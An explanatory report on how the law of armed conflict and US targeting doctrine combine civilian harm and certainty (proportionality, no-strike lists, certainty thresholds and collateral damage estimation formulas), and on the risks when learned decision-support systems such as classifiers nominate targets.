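# How military targeting doctrine adds up harm and certainty, and whether learned targeting aids keep its rules

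## What does the law of targeting ask an attacker to judge, and what is an aggregation rule?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces select people and objects to attack and choose a response to each. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, restricts these choices. Most of the restrictions are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Its rules on attack are Articles 48 to 58 (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, 1977).

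The rules fall under three duties. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to verify a target and take feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm. An attacker must decide whether to attack based on considerations that share no common unit and may not all be quantities, such as certainty about who is in a building, the number of civilians who may die there, and the gain from destroying it.

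### The treaty rules in outline

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside certain listed categories, chiefly members of armed forces and organised militias. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one. A civilian population keeps its protection even if there are some fighters within it. Under Article 51, individual civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

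Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The same bridge can therefore be a military objective while an army's supplies cross it and a civilian object again once the front has moved. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, contributes to military action, the attacker must presume that it does not. Neither article gives a figure for how much doubt triggers its presumption.

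Proportionality appears twice in the treaty. Article 51 lists disproportionate attacks as a type of indiscriminate attack, and Article 57 instructs planners to avoid them. Both articles concern the harm an attacker may expect and the advantage the attacker anticipates, so the eventual death toll does not by itself settle whether an attack was lawful. The harm may be civilian deaths, civilian injuries, damage to civilian property, or any combination of these. The treaty therefore requires someone to combine different kinds of harm, but it gives no weights for doing so and sets no number at which harm becomes "excessive". Article 51 also limits what an attacker may combine on the military side of the comparison, by prohibiting bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one.

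Article 57 requires precautions throughout an attack. Those who plan or decide upon it must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must warn civilians in advance where circumstances permit. If several objectives would yield a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. The attacker must still take these precautions if the enemy breaks the rules, for example by hiding behind civilians.

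### Who is bound

Treaties bind only the states that ratify them. The Dutch Treaty Database, in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, lists 175 parties to Protocol I, among them Russia, Ukraine, China, France and the United Kingdom. Andorra was the latest to join, in June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in December 1977 but have not ratified. Israel, India and Türkiye do not appear in the register.

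Custom, a general practice that states accept as law, binds these states instead. In 2005 the ICRC published a study that sought to identify the customary rules of war from the conduct and statements of governments worldwide. Maritano (2025), in *Twenty years on*, reports that the study lists 161 rules, 135 of which apply both in wars between states and in conflicts such as civil wars, where far less treaty law applies. Proportionality is one of these rules. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, state it in the treaty's wording and find that it applies in both types of conflict. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces the duty to take precautions to Rule 15 of the same study.

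The ICRC advocates for these rules as well as cataloguing them, and Maritano, a legal adviser there, acknowledges that the study's method still draws criticism. Non-parties' own acceptance of these rules is better evidence. The US Department of Defense, announcing a revision of its law of war manual, described a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives". This is close to the presumptions in Articles 50 and 52, though the trigger is worded differently. For Israel, Human Rights Watch also relies on custom in *Applicable Legal Standards*, treating the ban on indiscriminate attacks as binding on every party to a conflict, whether or not it has joined the Protocol.

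Several parties declared their own interpretations when they joined, and some of these affect how an attacker adds up harm and advantage. Australia's declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database takes "military advantage" to mean the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts, and includes the security of the attacking forces. This lets a commander weigh civilian harm against a larger total than judging each strike separately would. Australia also declared that commanders necessarily decide on their assessment of the information available to them at the time, and Austria treated the information actually available as decisive.

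### The targeting cycle

Armed forces make these judgements through a recurring staff process called the targeting cycle. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, lists six phases: setting objectives, developing and prioritising targets, analysing options, assigning forces, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several national doctrines into four phases and note that in practice the phases overlap and work moves back and forth between them. Intelligence analysts gather the evidence on a proposed target and summarise it in a file. A military lawyer advises whether the law permits the attack. The commander makes the decision and is responsible for it. Because Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide", the legal duties fall on the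 staff as well as the commander. The staff also do much of the combining. Before a proposal arrives for approval, analysts have already turned many scattered reports into a statement about who is at the target and how sure the analysts are.

### Five ways to combine considerations

An aggregation rule combines several considerations, or harms to several people, into one ranking or decision. For example, if one university admits applicants on their average mark and another rejects anyone who failed even one exam, the two will admit different people from the same applications.

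Five simple forms of aggregation rule cover most of the targeting doctrine discussed below. The table gives four proposals with invented figures, and its points don't correspond to any real scale.

| Proposal | Protected place? | Ratings of three pieces of evidence (0–10) | Expected civilian casualties | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 9, 9, 3 | 4 | 9 |
| B | no | 7, 6, 6 | 1 | 5 |
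| C | no | 8, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 |
| D | yes, a school | 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 8 |

A filter excludes options of a given kind before any comparison. One example is a no-strike list, a register of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack unless someone formally changes their status. The filter removes D regardless of its advantage.

A threshold divides a scale at a chosen point. If any proposal with more than three expected casualties must go to a higher headquarters, then A must go and B and C need not. Four expected casualties have the same effect as forty under this rule, and zero has the same effect as three.

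A sum lets more of one thing make up for less of another. If we subtract one point of advantage for each expected casualty, A scores 5, B scores 4 and C scores 2. But the order depends on how many points we subtract per casualty. If that number is *w*, the three scores are 9 − 4*w*, 5 − *w* and 2. A leads when *w* is below 4/3, B leads between 4/3 and 3, and C leads above 3. An attacker has to choose *w* before calculating the sum, and Article 51 does not give a value for it.

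A worst-case rule uses only the lowest or the highest rating. If an identification is only as good as its weakest piece of evidence, A rates 3, B rates 6 and C rates 5, so B comes first. An average of the same ratings would put A first, because its two strong reports would offset its weak one. The rule uses the highest rating when, for example, a whole building takes the risk rating of its most endangered part.

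The remaining form is a ranking that gives one concern strict priority over another. Philosophers and economists call it lexical, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Ranking the proposals by expected casualties, with advantage as the tie-breaker, gives the order C, B, A. No gain in advantage can offset one additional expected casualty.

So the sum (at one point per casualty), the worst-case rule and the lexical ranking each rank a different target first among A, B and C, though all three use the same file. D, the school, is more worrying because without the filter it comes first under all three rules. It scores 8 in the sum whatever the value of *w*, its weakest evidence rates 9, and it ties with C on casualties and beats it on advantage. A system that reproduced all the weighing correctly but dropped the filter would therefore recommend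 the school.

The treaty has traces of several forms of aggregation rule. The definition of a military objective in Article 52 acts as a filter. The duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar objectives is a tie-breaker, based on danger to civilians, that applies when the military advantages are roughly equal. The term "excessive" is harder to classify. It resembles a threshold on civilian harm, but without a stated level, and it varies with the military advantage at stake.

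### How a machine can take over a rule

A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three things it can do: describe a situation (for instance, by filtering and flagging reports), predict (for instance, where enemy troops will move), and recommend an action. They contrast it with an autonomous weapon, which selects a target and applies force without human intervention. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to lethal force, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it.

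People disagree about how reassuring that is. Dorsey, whose paper deliberately focuses on risks, argues that people underrate these systems because they assume a human will catch the errors. She accepts that the tools can improve situational awareness and even help prevent violations. But she worries that they influence the commander's own reasoning, because a recommendation already combines the considerations the commander is supposed to weigh.

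Some decision-support systems involve no learning. A program that sorts reports by date, for example, follows a rule that anyone can read in its code. A learned model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions. In the simplest case, developers give it recorded examples, compare its outputs with the recorded answers, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this until the outputs fit well enough. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished model applies. A learned targeting aid is a decision-support system for targeting whose outputs depend on a model of this kind.

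There are three routes by which a machine can come to apply an aggregation rule, and the four invented proposals show how they differ.

Engineers can program the rule in by instructing the software to exclude protected places and then flag any proposal above three expected casualties. A reviewer can read these instructions and check them against the manual. The drawback is that every term needs a category or a number before the program will run, so an engineer who codes "excessive" must define a term that the treaty left open.

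Developers can instead fit the rule from past records by training a model on earlier proposals to predict which ones commanders approved. The model learns whatever weights best explain those decisions, and these may differ from the manual's rules. If staff always struck out schools before anyone opened a file, the record contains no refused school, so the model has no example from which to learn that filter and could rate D very highly.

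The third route is to use a general language model, a learned model that developers first fit to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing and then train further to follow instructions. That writing may include treaties and manuals, but also commentary, journalism and war fiction. If a user asks the model to rank the four proposals, it will produce an order even though no one has chosen a rule for it. Pasting the manual into the request does not guarantee that the manual alone determines the answer. One product may also combine routes, for example by applying a programmed filter before a fitted score and using a language model to write the summary.

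All three routes face the same difficulty. The law describes a judgement, using words such as "feasible" and "excessive" that depend on circumstances. Military manuals turn parts of that judgement into procedure through lists of protected places, a casualty estimate for each attack and levels of approval, and leave the rest to the commander. Software can receive only what somebody has written down or recorded, which favours the parts that were already procedure. Dorsey warns that proportionality may shrink to a numerical computation as a result. She traces this trend to the use of numerical thresholds and statistical models for targeting, well before AI.

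Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty requires a human to make the judgement or only requires that the analysis be complete and correct. Even a state that is content to hand the analysis to a machine has to know which rule the machine applies, partly because Article 36 obliges the state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. Records may be little help in identifying a rule, because they contain the casualty estimate as a figure, while the commander's reason for finding that figure excessive or acceptable may exist only in a conversation with the lawyer.

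## How certain must an attacker be that a target is military?

Distinction requires a yes-or-no decision about whether a person or place is a lawful target. The evidence is rarely conclusive, and may consist of a drone video, an intercepted call and an informant who could be mistaken. The staff must combine these into some degree of certainty and compare it with a threshold. The treaty doesn't specify how to combine the evidence or how high the threshold should be, and armed forces have filled these gaps with doctrine and policy.

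### Combining the evidence

Probability theory offers one method for combining reports about a person. Suppose experience suggests that one in four men who visit a building is a fighter, so the odds that any one visitor is a fighter are 1 to 3. A report about him multiplies those odds by how often such a report would arise if he were a fighter, divided by how often it would arise if he were a civilian. If this ratio is six, the odds become 6 to 3, a probability of 67%. Another report of equal strength raises them to 36 to 3, or 92%. A report that fits a civilian better has a ratio below one and lowers the odds.

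This multiplication assumes that the reports are independent. If both come from the same informant, the second adds nothing and the probability is still 67%, but an analyst who doesn't notice the shared source will believe it is 92%.

Analysts' existing beliefs can also distort how they read evidence. On 29 August 2021 US forces in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, because analysts took him for a member of Islamic State preparing a suicide attack. The officer who approved the strike heard that the team was "beyond reasonably certain" that the car matched the threat they were tracking. The US Air Force's inspector general later attributed the error partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Each ambiguous sighting then seems to be new evidence, although the original guess has shaped how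 people read it.

Compliance with the law therefore depends on how well commanders and lawyers understand intelligence work, including its vocabulary. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for probabilities from 55% upwards, and "confidence" for how much they trust the judgement itself. A high-confidence assessment that a man is likely a fighter can still leave a 45% chance that he is a civilian. Commanders also ask mostly for information about the enemy, so a file may contain little about civilian life at a site simply because nobody looked for it.

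### The standards in use

| Standard | Origin | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I | In case of doubt, treat the person, or the normally civilian object, as civilian |
| Substantial doubt | British military manual | Treat the person as civilian if substantial doubt remains after assessing the information |
| Reasonable certainty | US positive identification | Be reasonably certain that the target is a legitimate military one |
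| Near certainty | 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields | Be nearly certain of the target, and nearly certain that no non-combatant will be hurt |
| Presumption of protection | US Law of War Manual, 2023 revision | Presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective |

Read literally, the treaty's rule would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject that reading because states have never fought that way. They trace the vagueness to the conference that drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977. Delegates turned down an Australian proposal to presume civilian status until someone established otherwise, and a Belgian and British proposal to presume it until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.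 The conference left open how much doubt counts as "doubt". Later expert groups did little better. One air warfare manual defines it as the doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back, which is close to circular.

The American standard of positive identification appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), which binds US commands. The instruction makes commanders, analysts and weapons operators responsible for reaching "reasonable certainty". Schmitt and Schauss dislike the word "positive" because it suggests a fixed level of proof, and they think the law sets none. They also point out that rules of engagement sometimes use the term for requirements stricter than the law's. The "near certainty" standard of 2013 was likewise a policy, which a government can withdraw without changing its legal obligations.

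The US manual has changed the most. *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War*, published by Defence Connect, compares the 2016 and 2023 versions. In the 2016 version, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". In the 2023 version, commanders "must presume" that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The earlier drafters had worried that a presumption would increase the danger to civilians and weaken respect for the law, according to a passage quoted in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of articles from the Lieber Institute at West Point. Schmitt and Schauss, who both taught at the US Naval War College, had already called the older position legally wrong.

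Under the presumption, a commander with no information about a man must now treat him as a civilian. The rule does not specify how much evidence overcomes the presumption, and "indicates" could mean 51% or 95% certainty. A practitioner who had advised on targets under the older guidance made this complaint in the same Lieber Institute series, arguing that some doubt almost always exists and that a lawyer must now invoke a presumption without being able to state what overcomes it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, similarly found the changes significant as legal interpretation but confusing to implement. The complaint is fair, though it applies equally to the treaty and to "reasonable certainty", since neither specifies a number.

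### What a threshold implies about mistakes

Any threshold contains a judgement about how bad one mistake is compared with another. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a fighter, *a* the cost of attacking a civilian, and *b* the cost of sparing a fighter. An attack does harm by mistake only if the person is a civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. Restraint is a mistake only if the person is a fighter, so its expected cost is *pb*. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

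(1 − *p*)*a* < *pb*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The threshold is therefore *p\** = *a*/(*a* + *b*). If attacking a civilian is nine times as bad as sparing a fighter (*a* = 9*b*), the attacker must be at least 90% certain. If it is nineteen times as bad, the attacker must be at least 95% certain. Conversely, anyone who accepts an attack at 50% certainty implicitly treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

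The formula covers only mistaken identity, not harm to bystanders, which falls under proportionality. It also allows only two options, though waiting for more evidence often does less harm than either mistake. There is no agreed way to measure *a* or *b*. The formula is still useful for showing what people disagree about when they argue over certainty.

### Should the threshold move with the stakes?

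Schmitt and Schauss argue that the law tolerates more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They compare the value of the effect an attacker wants, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, with the harm of a mistaken attack, multiplied by the chance of causing it. The chance of achieving the effect combines the chances that the identification is right, that the attack physically succeeds, and that this success produces the wider effect. For an attack on a person, physical success is about equally probable whoever the person turns out to be, so it cancels from both sides. This leaves the threshold formula, with *b* equal to the value of the effect multiplied by the chance that the target's death would produce it.

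In an invented example with *a* fixed at 9, attacking an ordinary fighter with *b* = 1 requires 90% certainty, a commander with *b* = 9 requires 50%, and a leader with *b* = 27 requires 25%. At 25%, the attack goes ahead even though the person is three times as likely to be a civilian as to be the leader. Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formulae mechanically, and they accept that speculation can never justify an attack. But they set no numerical minimum for certainty, and none follows from the algebra.

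Adil Haque, a law professor whose view they summarise, does set a minimum. He too lets the required certainty fall as the danger from the suspected fighter rises, but never below a reasonable belief. For a belief to be reasonable, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against and be solid enough to support any belief at all. Suppose a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, Haque would require the soldier to be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents. If they seem about to attack a similar number of people, he would require only reasonable confidence, and if they threaten many more, only reasonable belief. Haque argues on moral grounds that killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who then kills an innocent person. In the formula, this means that *a* exceeds *b* even when one life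 is at risk on each side.

In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Corn (2012) proposes that the certainty an attacker needs should depend on the kind of target, not its value. Corn, a former US Army lawyer, borrows from American rules on police searches, which require more information for more intrusive searches. For enemy troops and bases, he would accept reasonable suspicion, meaning some specific facts interpreted in light of experience. Civilian buildings would require probable cause, a fair probability that they have become military objectives. Before attacking a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities, an attacker would need to conclude that the person was more likely than not doing so. Corn rejects a single standard, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt, as too rigid for combat.

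All three positions allow the standard to vary, but they disagree about what may change it. Schmitt and Schauss draw an analogy to proportionality, which already permits more civilian harm for a greater advantage. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because proportionality governs harm to bystanders near a lawful target, whereas distinction forbids making a civilian the target at all, however much an attacker would gain. They have better support in the ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation, which makes the standard of doubt depend on the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm an error would do to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. But these factors concern the consequences of error, and they capture only part of a target's value. Haque's floor removes the formula's worst results with little military disadvantage, since it blocks only attacks on people whom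 the evidence does not clearly show to be fighters. Corn's minimum for civilians is harder to defend, because at 50% it makes *a* equal to *b*, which fits poorly with his own premise that errors about people are the gravest.

### The no-strike list as a filter

The no-strike list is the filter that removed the school in the earlier invented example, whatever its military value.

In their 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide civilian objects into two categories. Category I includes hospitals, schools, embassies, places of worship, refugee camps and dams whose failure would flood civilian areas, and it usually forms the core of the no-strike list. Category II covers the rest, such as homes, markets, power stations and food stores, which may or may not go on the list. Every facility in the US military's database has a code for its function. Staff build the list by retrieving all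 facilities with protected codes and adding others as they learn of them. They must check each target against the latest version of the list before an attack, and compare the no-strike and target lists whenever either changes.

The filter depends on the accuracy of these records. Under the instruction, staff are to check for wrong coordinates, wrong codes and duplicate entries, any of which can leave a hospital unprotected. A listed clinic can still be harmed if it stands beside a lawful target, because the commander may attack the target after weighing the expected damage to the clinic.

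A place loses its protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes, for example by storing weapons in a hospital. The attacker must first give a warning, and the enemy must fail to heed it. Staff then add a second code to the facility's record to mark the hostile use, move the place from the no-strike list to a target list, and record the date and reason. Only the regional commander or a delegate may approve the change, unless a higher authority decides otherwise. The instruction waives the paperwork when intelligence confirms hostile use and the target is time-sensitive, or when troops are taking fire from the place, so in those cases the check depends on the judgement of people under great pressure.

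Places of unknown function go into Category II, so staff must treat them as protected. The Joint Chiefs give no reason, but their definition of positive identification implies one. It requires a "functionally and geospatially defined" object of attack, and a building of unknown function does not meet that description. The default is also consistent with the presumption in Article 52 and with the instruction's rule that human shields count as protected if no one can tell whether they are there willingly. US forces thus had a policy of protecting buildings of unknown function by default years before their legal manual included a presumption.

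The instruction is less protective once a place has lost its status. If the place shows no sign of returning to its original function within twelve months, commands should work to deactivate its protected code. Missing information therefore keeps a building protected until someone accuses it of hostile use, and after that it counts against the building. Software has to apply both defaults. A program that finds no record of a building should return "protected", but a careless design could easily treat the empty result as "no objection".

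### Why an accurate classifier can nominate many civilians

A learned targeting aid that nominates people is a classifier that sorts a population into suspected fighters and everyone else. Its results depend heavily on the base rate, the share of the population who really are fighters. Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 adults are fighters, and a classifier finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians.

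| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly labels 98.8% of the population, but 9,800 of the 27,800 people it flags, or 35%, are civilians. Civilians outnumber fighters 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many errors.

The same software would perform differently in a district with a different share of fighters. If 10% of the adults were fighters, about 9% of the people it flagged would be civilians. If only 0.5% were fighters, 69% of those flagged would be civilians. A test result from one district is therefore a poor guide to the next unless the share of fighters is similar, and an army seldom knows that share.

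With no other evidence, a flagged person in the original example has a 65% chance of being a fighter. That is well below a 90% threshold but satisfies "more likely than not", so a force that applied Corn's minimum to the flag alone could attack everyone on the list, including the 9,800 civilians. Corn was writing about commanders who judge one case at a time, and a standard that seems tolerable for a single hard decision can be disastrous when a machine applies it to a whole population.

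### What the duty to verify requires when a system nominates the target

Article 57's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target still applies when software proposes the target. The 2023 revision of the US manual added a section on this duty with examples of common precautions, while the US Department of Defense stressed that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that the duty starts long before a person approves the machine's proposal, which is the stage most discussion has concentrated on. In Wolf's account, it covers deciding which groups the law allows a force to attack, choosing a sorting method, choosing the features the system looks for, the sorting itself, and later finding the person. Care at one stage is wasted if another fails. NATO bombed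 the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it had mistaken the building for a different one, and more care over the legal status of the intended target would not have prevented that.

The choice of features matters most for a learned system. Some features are facts that make a person targetable, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group, and others are proxies that tend to accompany those facts. A uniform is a strong proxy, while changing phones often and belonging to a chat group with a known militant are weak ones. *+972 Magazine* reported that Lavender, an Israeli system, used weak proxies of this kind. Wolf treats that disputed report as an illustration and does not assume it is accurate. A system can combine many weak proxies into a stronger one, but its output is still a correlation, and changing phones does not make a person targetable under the law.

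Wolf's precautions begin with measuring how often the system flags civilians, because without that figure no one can judge whether a further safeguard is worth the burden it imposes. Wolf defines the rate of false positives as the share of civilians whom the system wrongly flags, but in one example he uses the term for the share of flagged people who are civilians. In the example above, those figures are 1% and 35%, respectively. A commander who thinks that only 1% of the flagged people are civilians will badly underestimate the danger. Both figures are also hard to obtain in wartime, because an army knows the true status of relatively few people, and those people may not resemble the ones the system flags.

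On Wolf's reading, a precaution is "feasible", and so required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs military drawbacks such as delay, extra staff and missed targets. States therefore have a heavier duty to take precautions when a system makes more errors. Halving the errors of a system that is wrong about two nominations in ten saves many more lives than halving those of a system that is wrong about one in a hundred, so it justifies a longer delay.

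A human operator can check the system's result by reviewing its data and judging whether the result seems plausible, or by bringing in evidence the system has not used. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time available, and people tend to trust a machine's proposals too much. Rereading the same data also adds little in principle, because the flag already reflects it. New evidence is more useful. In the example, the flag leaves odds of 18,000 to 9,800 that the person is a fighter rather than a civilian. To reach 90% certainty, the operator would need independent evidence that is 4.9 times as likely to turn up for a fighter as for a civilian. For 95%, the ratio is 10.3.

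According to the *+972* report, Lavender's operators checked only that the person was male. Suppose every fighter in the example is a man and half of the wrongly flagged civilians are women. Fighters are then twice as likely as wrongly flagged civilians to pass the check, a ratio of two. The check removes 4,900 civilians from the list and leaves 4,900, who make up 21% of the remaining 22,900 names. If the classifier had already taken sex into account, the check would remove fewer civilians.

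At one hour per name, a fuller check of 27,800 nominations would occupy about fourteen people for a year. A force without those people can shorten the list by using a stricter setting. Such a setting might find only half of the fighters but wrongly flag just 0.05% of civilians, which would give 10,490 names, 490 of them civilians. Civilians would fall from 35% of the list to under 5%, but the system would miss 10,000 fighters instead of 2,000. Whoever chooses the setting decides how to trade missed fighters against wrongly flagged civilians, often long before a commander sees a name.

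## How does collateral damage estimation turn people into a number?

Once staff have accepted a target as military, they have to judge what an attack would do to nearby civilians. US forces use collateral damage estimation, a standard staff procedure for judging whether an attack endangers civilians and, if so, how many. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in the same 2009 instruction that governs the no-strike list. The method draws on weapons tests, computer models and observations from past combat, and staff should adjust the results to what they know about the place. The last step produces the casualty estimate, which is the number of civilian casualties expected from one attack.

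### Five questions and five levels

The Joint Chiefs reduce the procedure to five questions:

1. Can the staff positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places, involuntary human shields or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack injure or kill?
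5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

Question 5 has two parts. Whether the harm is excessive is the legal judgement that proportionality requires, while the level of command is a matter of internal rules. Later in the instruction, the Joint Chiefs say that the last stage of the analysis answers questions 4 and 5, but they quote only the part of question 5 about the level of command. Comparing a number with a limit can answer that part, but the commander still has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

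An analyst answers the questions by working through up to five levels.

| Level | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the target is valid, and who or what is inside the widest hazard area, which allows for almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | A narrower hazard area that takes account of precision and the size of the target |
| 3 | Hazard areas for particular weapons |
| 4 | All remaining ways to reduce the harm, and how sturdy the nearby buildings are |
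| 5 | How many civilian casualties to expect if harm seems unavoidable |

At each of the first four levels, the analyst looks for civilians and civilian objects inside the hazard area. If there are none, or the risk to them is below the level's threshold, the assessment is "low" and the analysis ends. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst goes on to the next level, so only Level 5 can end in a final "high". Each level adds restrictions on how the attack may take place. These restrictions can make the mission more likely to fail or put the attacking forces in more danger, so the method trades off risks to the mission, the forces and civilians.

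A strike assessed as "low" can still hurt people. In Levels 1 to 3, the threshold is a 10% chance of a serious or lethal wound to a person standing in the open in summer clothes. In Level 4, it is 1% structural damage to nearby buildings, because the method assumes that people indoors are hurt mainly by collapsing walls and debris. If 200 people stood just outside the hazard area, each with a 5% chance of a serious wound, ten would be seriously wounded on average, but the assessment would be "low", the same as for one person. The real risk at the boundary is often below the threshold, because the radii include an allowance for inaccuracy and are rounded up in the tables. Even so, a threshold on each person's risk excludes small risks before they are added up across a large group.

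The procedure also stops at the first acceptable answer. An attack with an 8% risk to a bystander and another with a 1% risk can both be "low" at the same level, and the low/high test gives no reason to choose the safer one. A "low" assessment therefore shows only that the risk is below a threshold somebody chose in advance, not that the attackers have met their duty to minimise civilian harm.

### The casualty formula

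Attacks reach Level 5 when civilians remain at risk after the analyst has tried every known way to reduce the harm. All dual-use targets go there too, as do most targets that could release toxic clouds or cause environmental disasters. For each affected building or outdoor area, the analyst then calculates

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000 sq ft) × (people per 1,000 sq ft) × casualty factor.

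Analysts calculate the affected floor area by multiplying the length and width of the part of the building inside the hazard area by the number of floors. They ignore the curve of the hazard area's edge, which tends to overstate the floor area. They take the number of people per 1,000 square feet (93 square metres) from a regional table of typical densities for each kind of place by day, by night and during special events. If intelligence about a particular building gives a better figure, they should use that instead.

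In the 2009 instruction, the casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. The higher value applies to people outdoors and to any building with some part in the inner half of the hazard radius. The lower value applies to buildings that only the outer half reaches. The analyst adds up the results for all the places and rounds the total up to a whole number.

In an invented example, an attack affects two buildings where there are 3 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day.

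| | Affected floor area (sq ft) | Casualty factor | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building A | 2,000 | 1.0 | 6 | 3 |
| Building B | 4,000 | 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | 9 | 4.5 |
| Casualty estimate | | | 9 | 5 |

Now suppose a corner of building B lies just within the inner half of the radius. The factor for the whole building becomes 1.0, so B contributes 12 casualties at night and 6 by day, and the total estimates rise to 18 and 9. A small map error can therefore double the night estimate, even though the danger to most of B's residents is almost the same.

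Time of day has a similar effect. If analysts can't tell when people in a region come and go, the instruction has them switch between the day and night densities at twilight. The estimate in the example then drops from 9 to 5 at dawn, even if everyone is still at home.

Analysts round only the total, so small contributions don't each become a whole casualty. If ten sheds contribute 0.3 each, they add 3 to the estimate, whereas rounding each shed separately would add 10. But any total above zero becomes at least 1, so the commander sees 1 whether the total was 0.1 or 0.9.

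The formula also sets weights that the treaty leaves open. A wounded person counts the same as a dead one, because "casualties" covers both, and everyone counts equally, whatever their age. The total leaves out property damage, although Articles 51 and 57 require an attacker to weigh it. A commander who wants to consider a ruined bakery or the difference between a broken arm and a death has to do so separately.

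The estimate is also a single figure that doesn't show how widely the outcome could vary. In the first version of the example, 12 people are in the affected part of building B at night, and the factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of 3 casualties. The factor could mean that each person has an independent 25% chance of being hurt, or that there is a 25% chance that the building collapses and hurts all 12. The average is 3 in both cases, but in the second case the attack usually hurts nobody.

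Averages across buildings hide even more. Suppose a table correctly gives an average of six people per house on a street of ten houses, but all sixty residents are sheltering in one basement. An analyst who doesn't know this will estimate up to six casualties whichever house is the target. That estimate is too high for the nine empty houses and too low by a factor of ten for the house where everyone is sheltering.

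### Worst cases first, then a sum

The procedure applies several of the aggregation rules from the start of this report in sequence. Target validation is a filter, and each low/high decision is a threshold. Until Level 5, the test resembles a worst-case rule, because only the most endangered place affects the result, however many others there are.

At Level 4, the analyst measures the distance from each aimpoint, the exact spot the attackers intend to hit, to the civilian buildings around it. The target receives one assessment, which is "low" only if the nearest building is far enough away. On this reading, one badly placed aimpoint is enough to send the whole target to Level 5.

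The analyst may assess each building separately or use the nearest or weakest one to represent them all, and this choice can change the risk rating. Suppose, with invented distances, that a sturdy house is 40 metres away and needs 30 metres of clearance, while a flimsy one is 50 metres away and needs 60. The analyst will rate the risk "low" if they consider only the nearest house, but "high" if they consider the weakest or check both.

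Level 5 replaces the worst case with a sum, so forty houses too close to a target no longer give the same result as one. But the analyst leaves a house out of the sum if other civilian buildings stand between it and the target and shield it.

The staff then compare the total with the casualty limit in force. They rate the target "low" at Level 5 if the total is at or below the limit, and refer the decision up the chain of command if it is higher.

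### Dual-use sites, human shields and toxic hazards

A dual-use target is an object that serves both military and civilian purposes, such as a power station or a national telephone exchange. Its civilian workers count as potential casualties whatever the rules of engagement say about attacking it. If intelligence staff have estimated how many people are inside, the analyst uses their figure. If they haven't, under the 2009 instruction the analyst counts everyone likely to be there as a civilian casualty, even if the hazard area covers only part of the building. For an exchange with 100,000 square feet of floor space and one person per 1,000 square feet, the estimate is 100 casualties.

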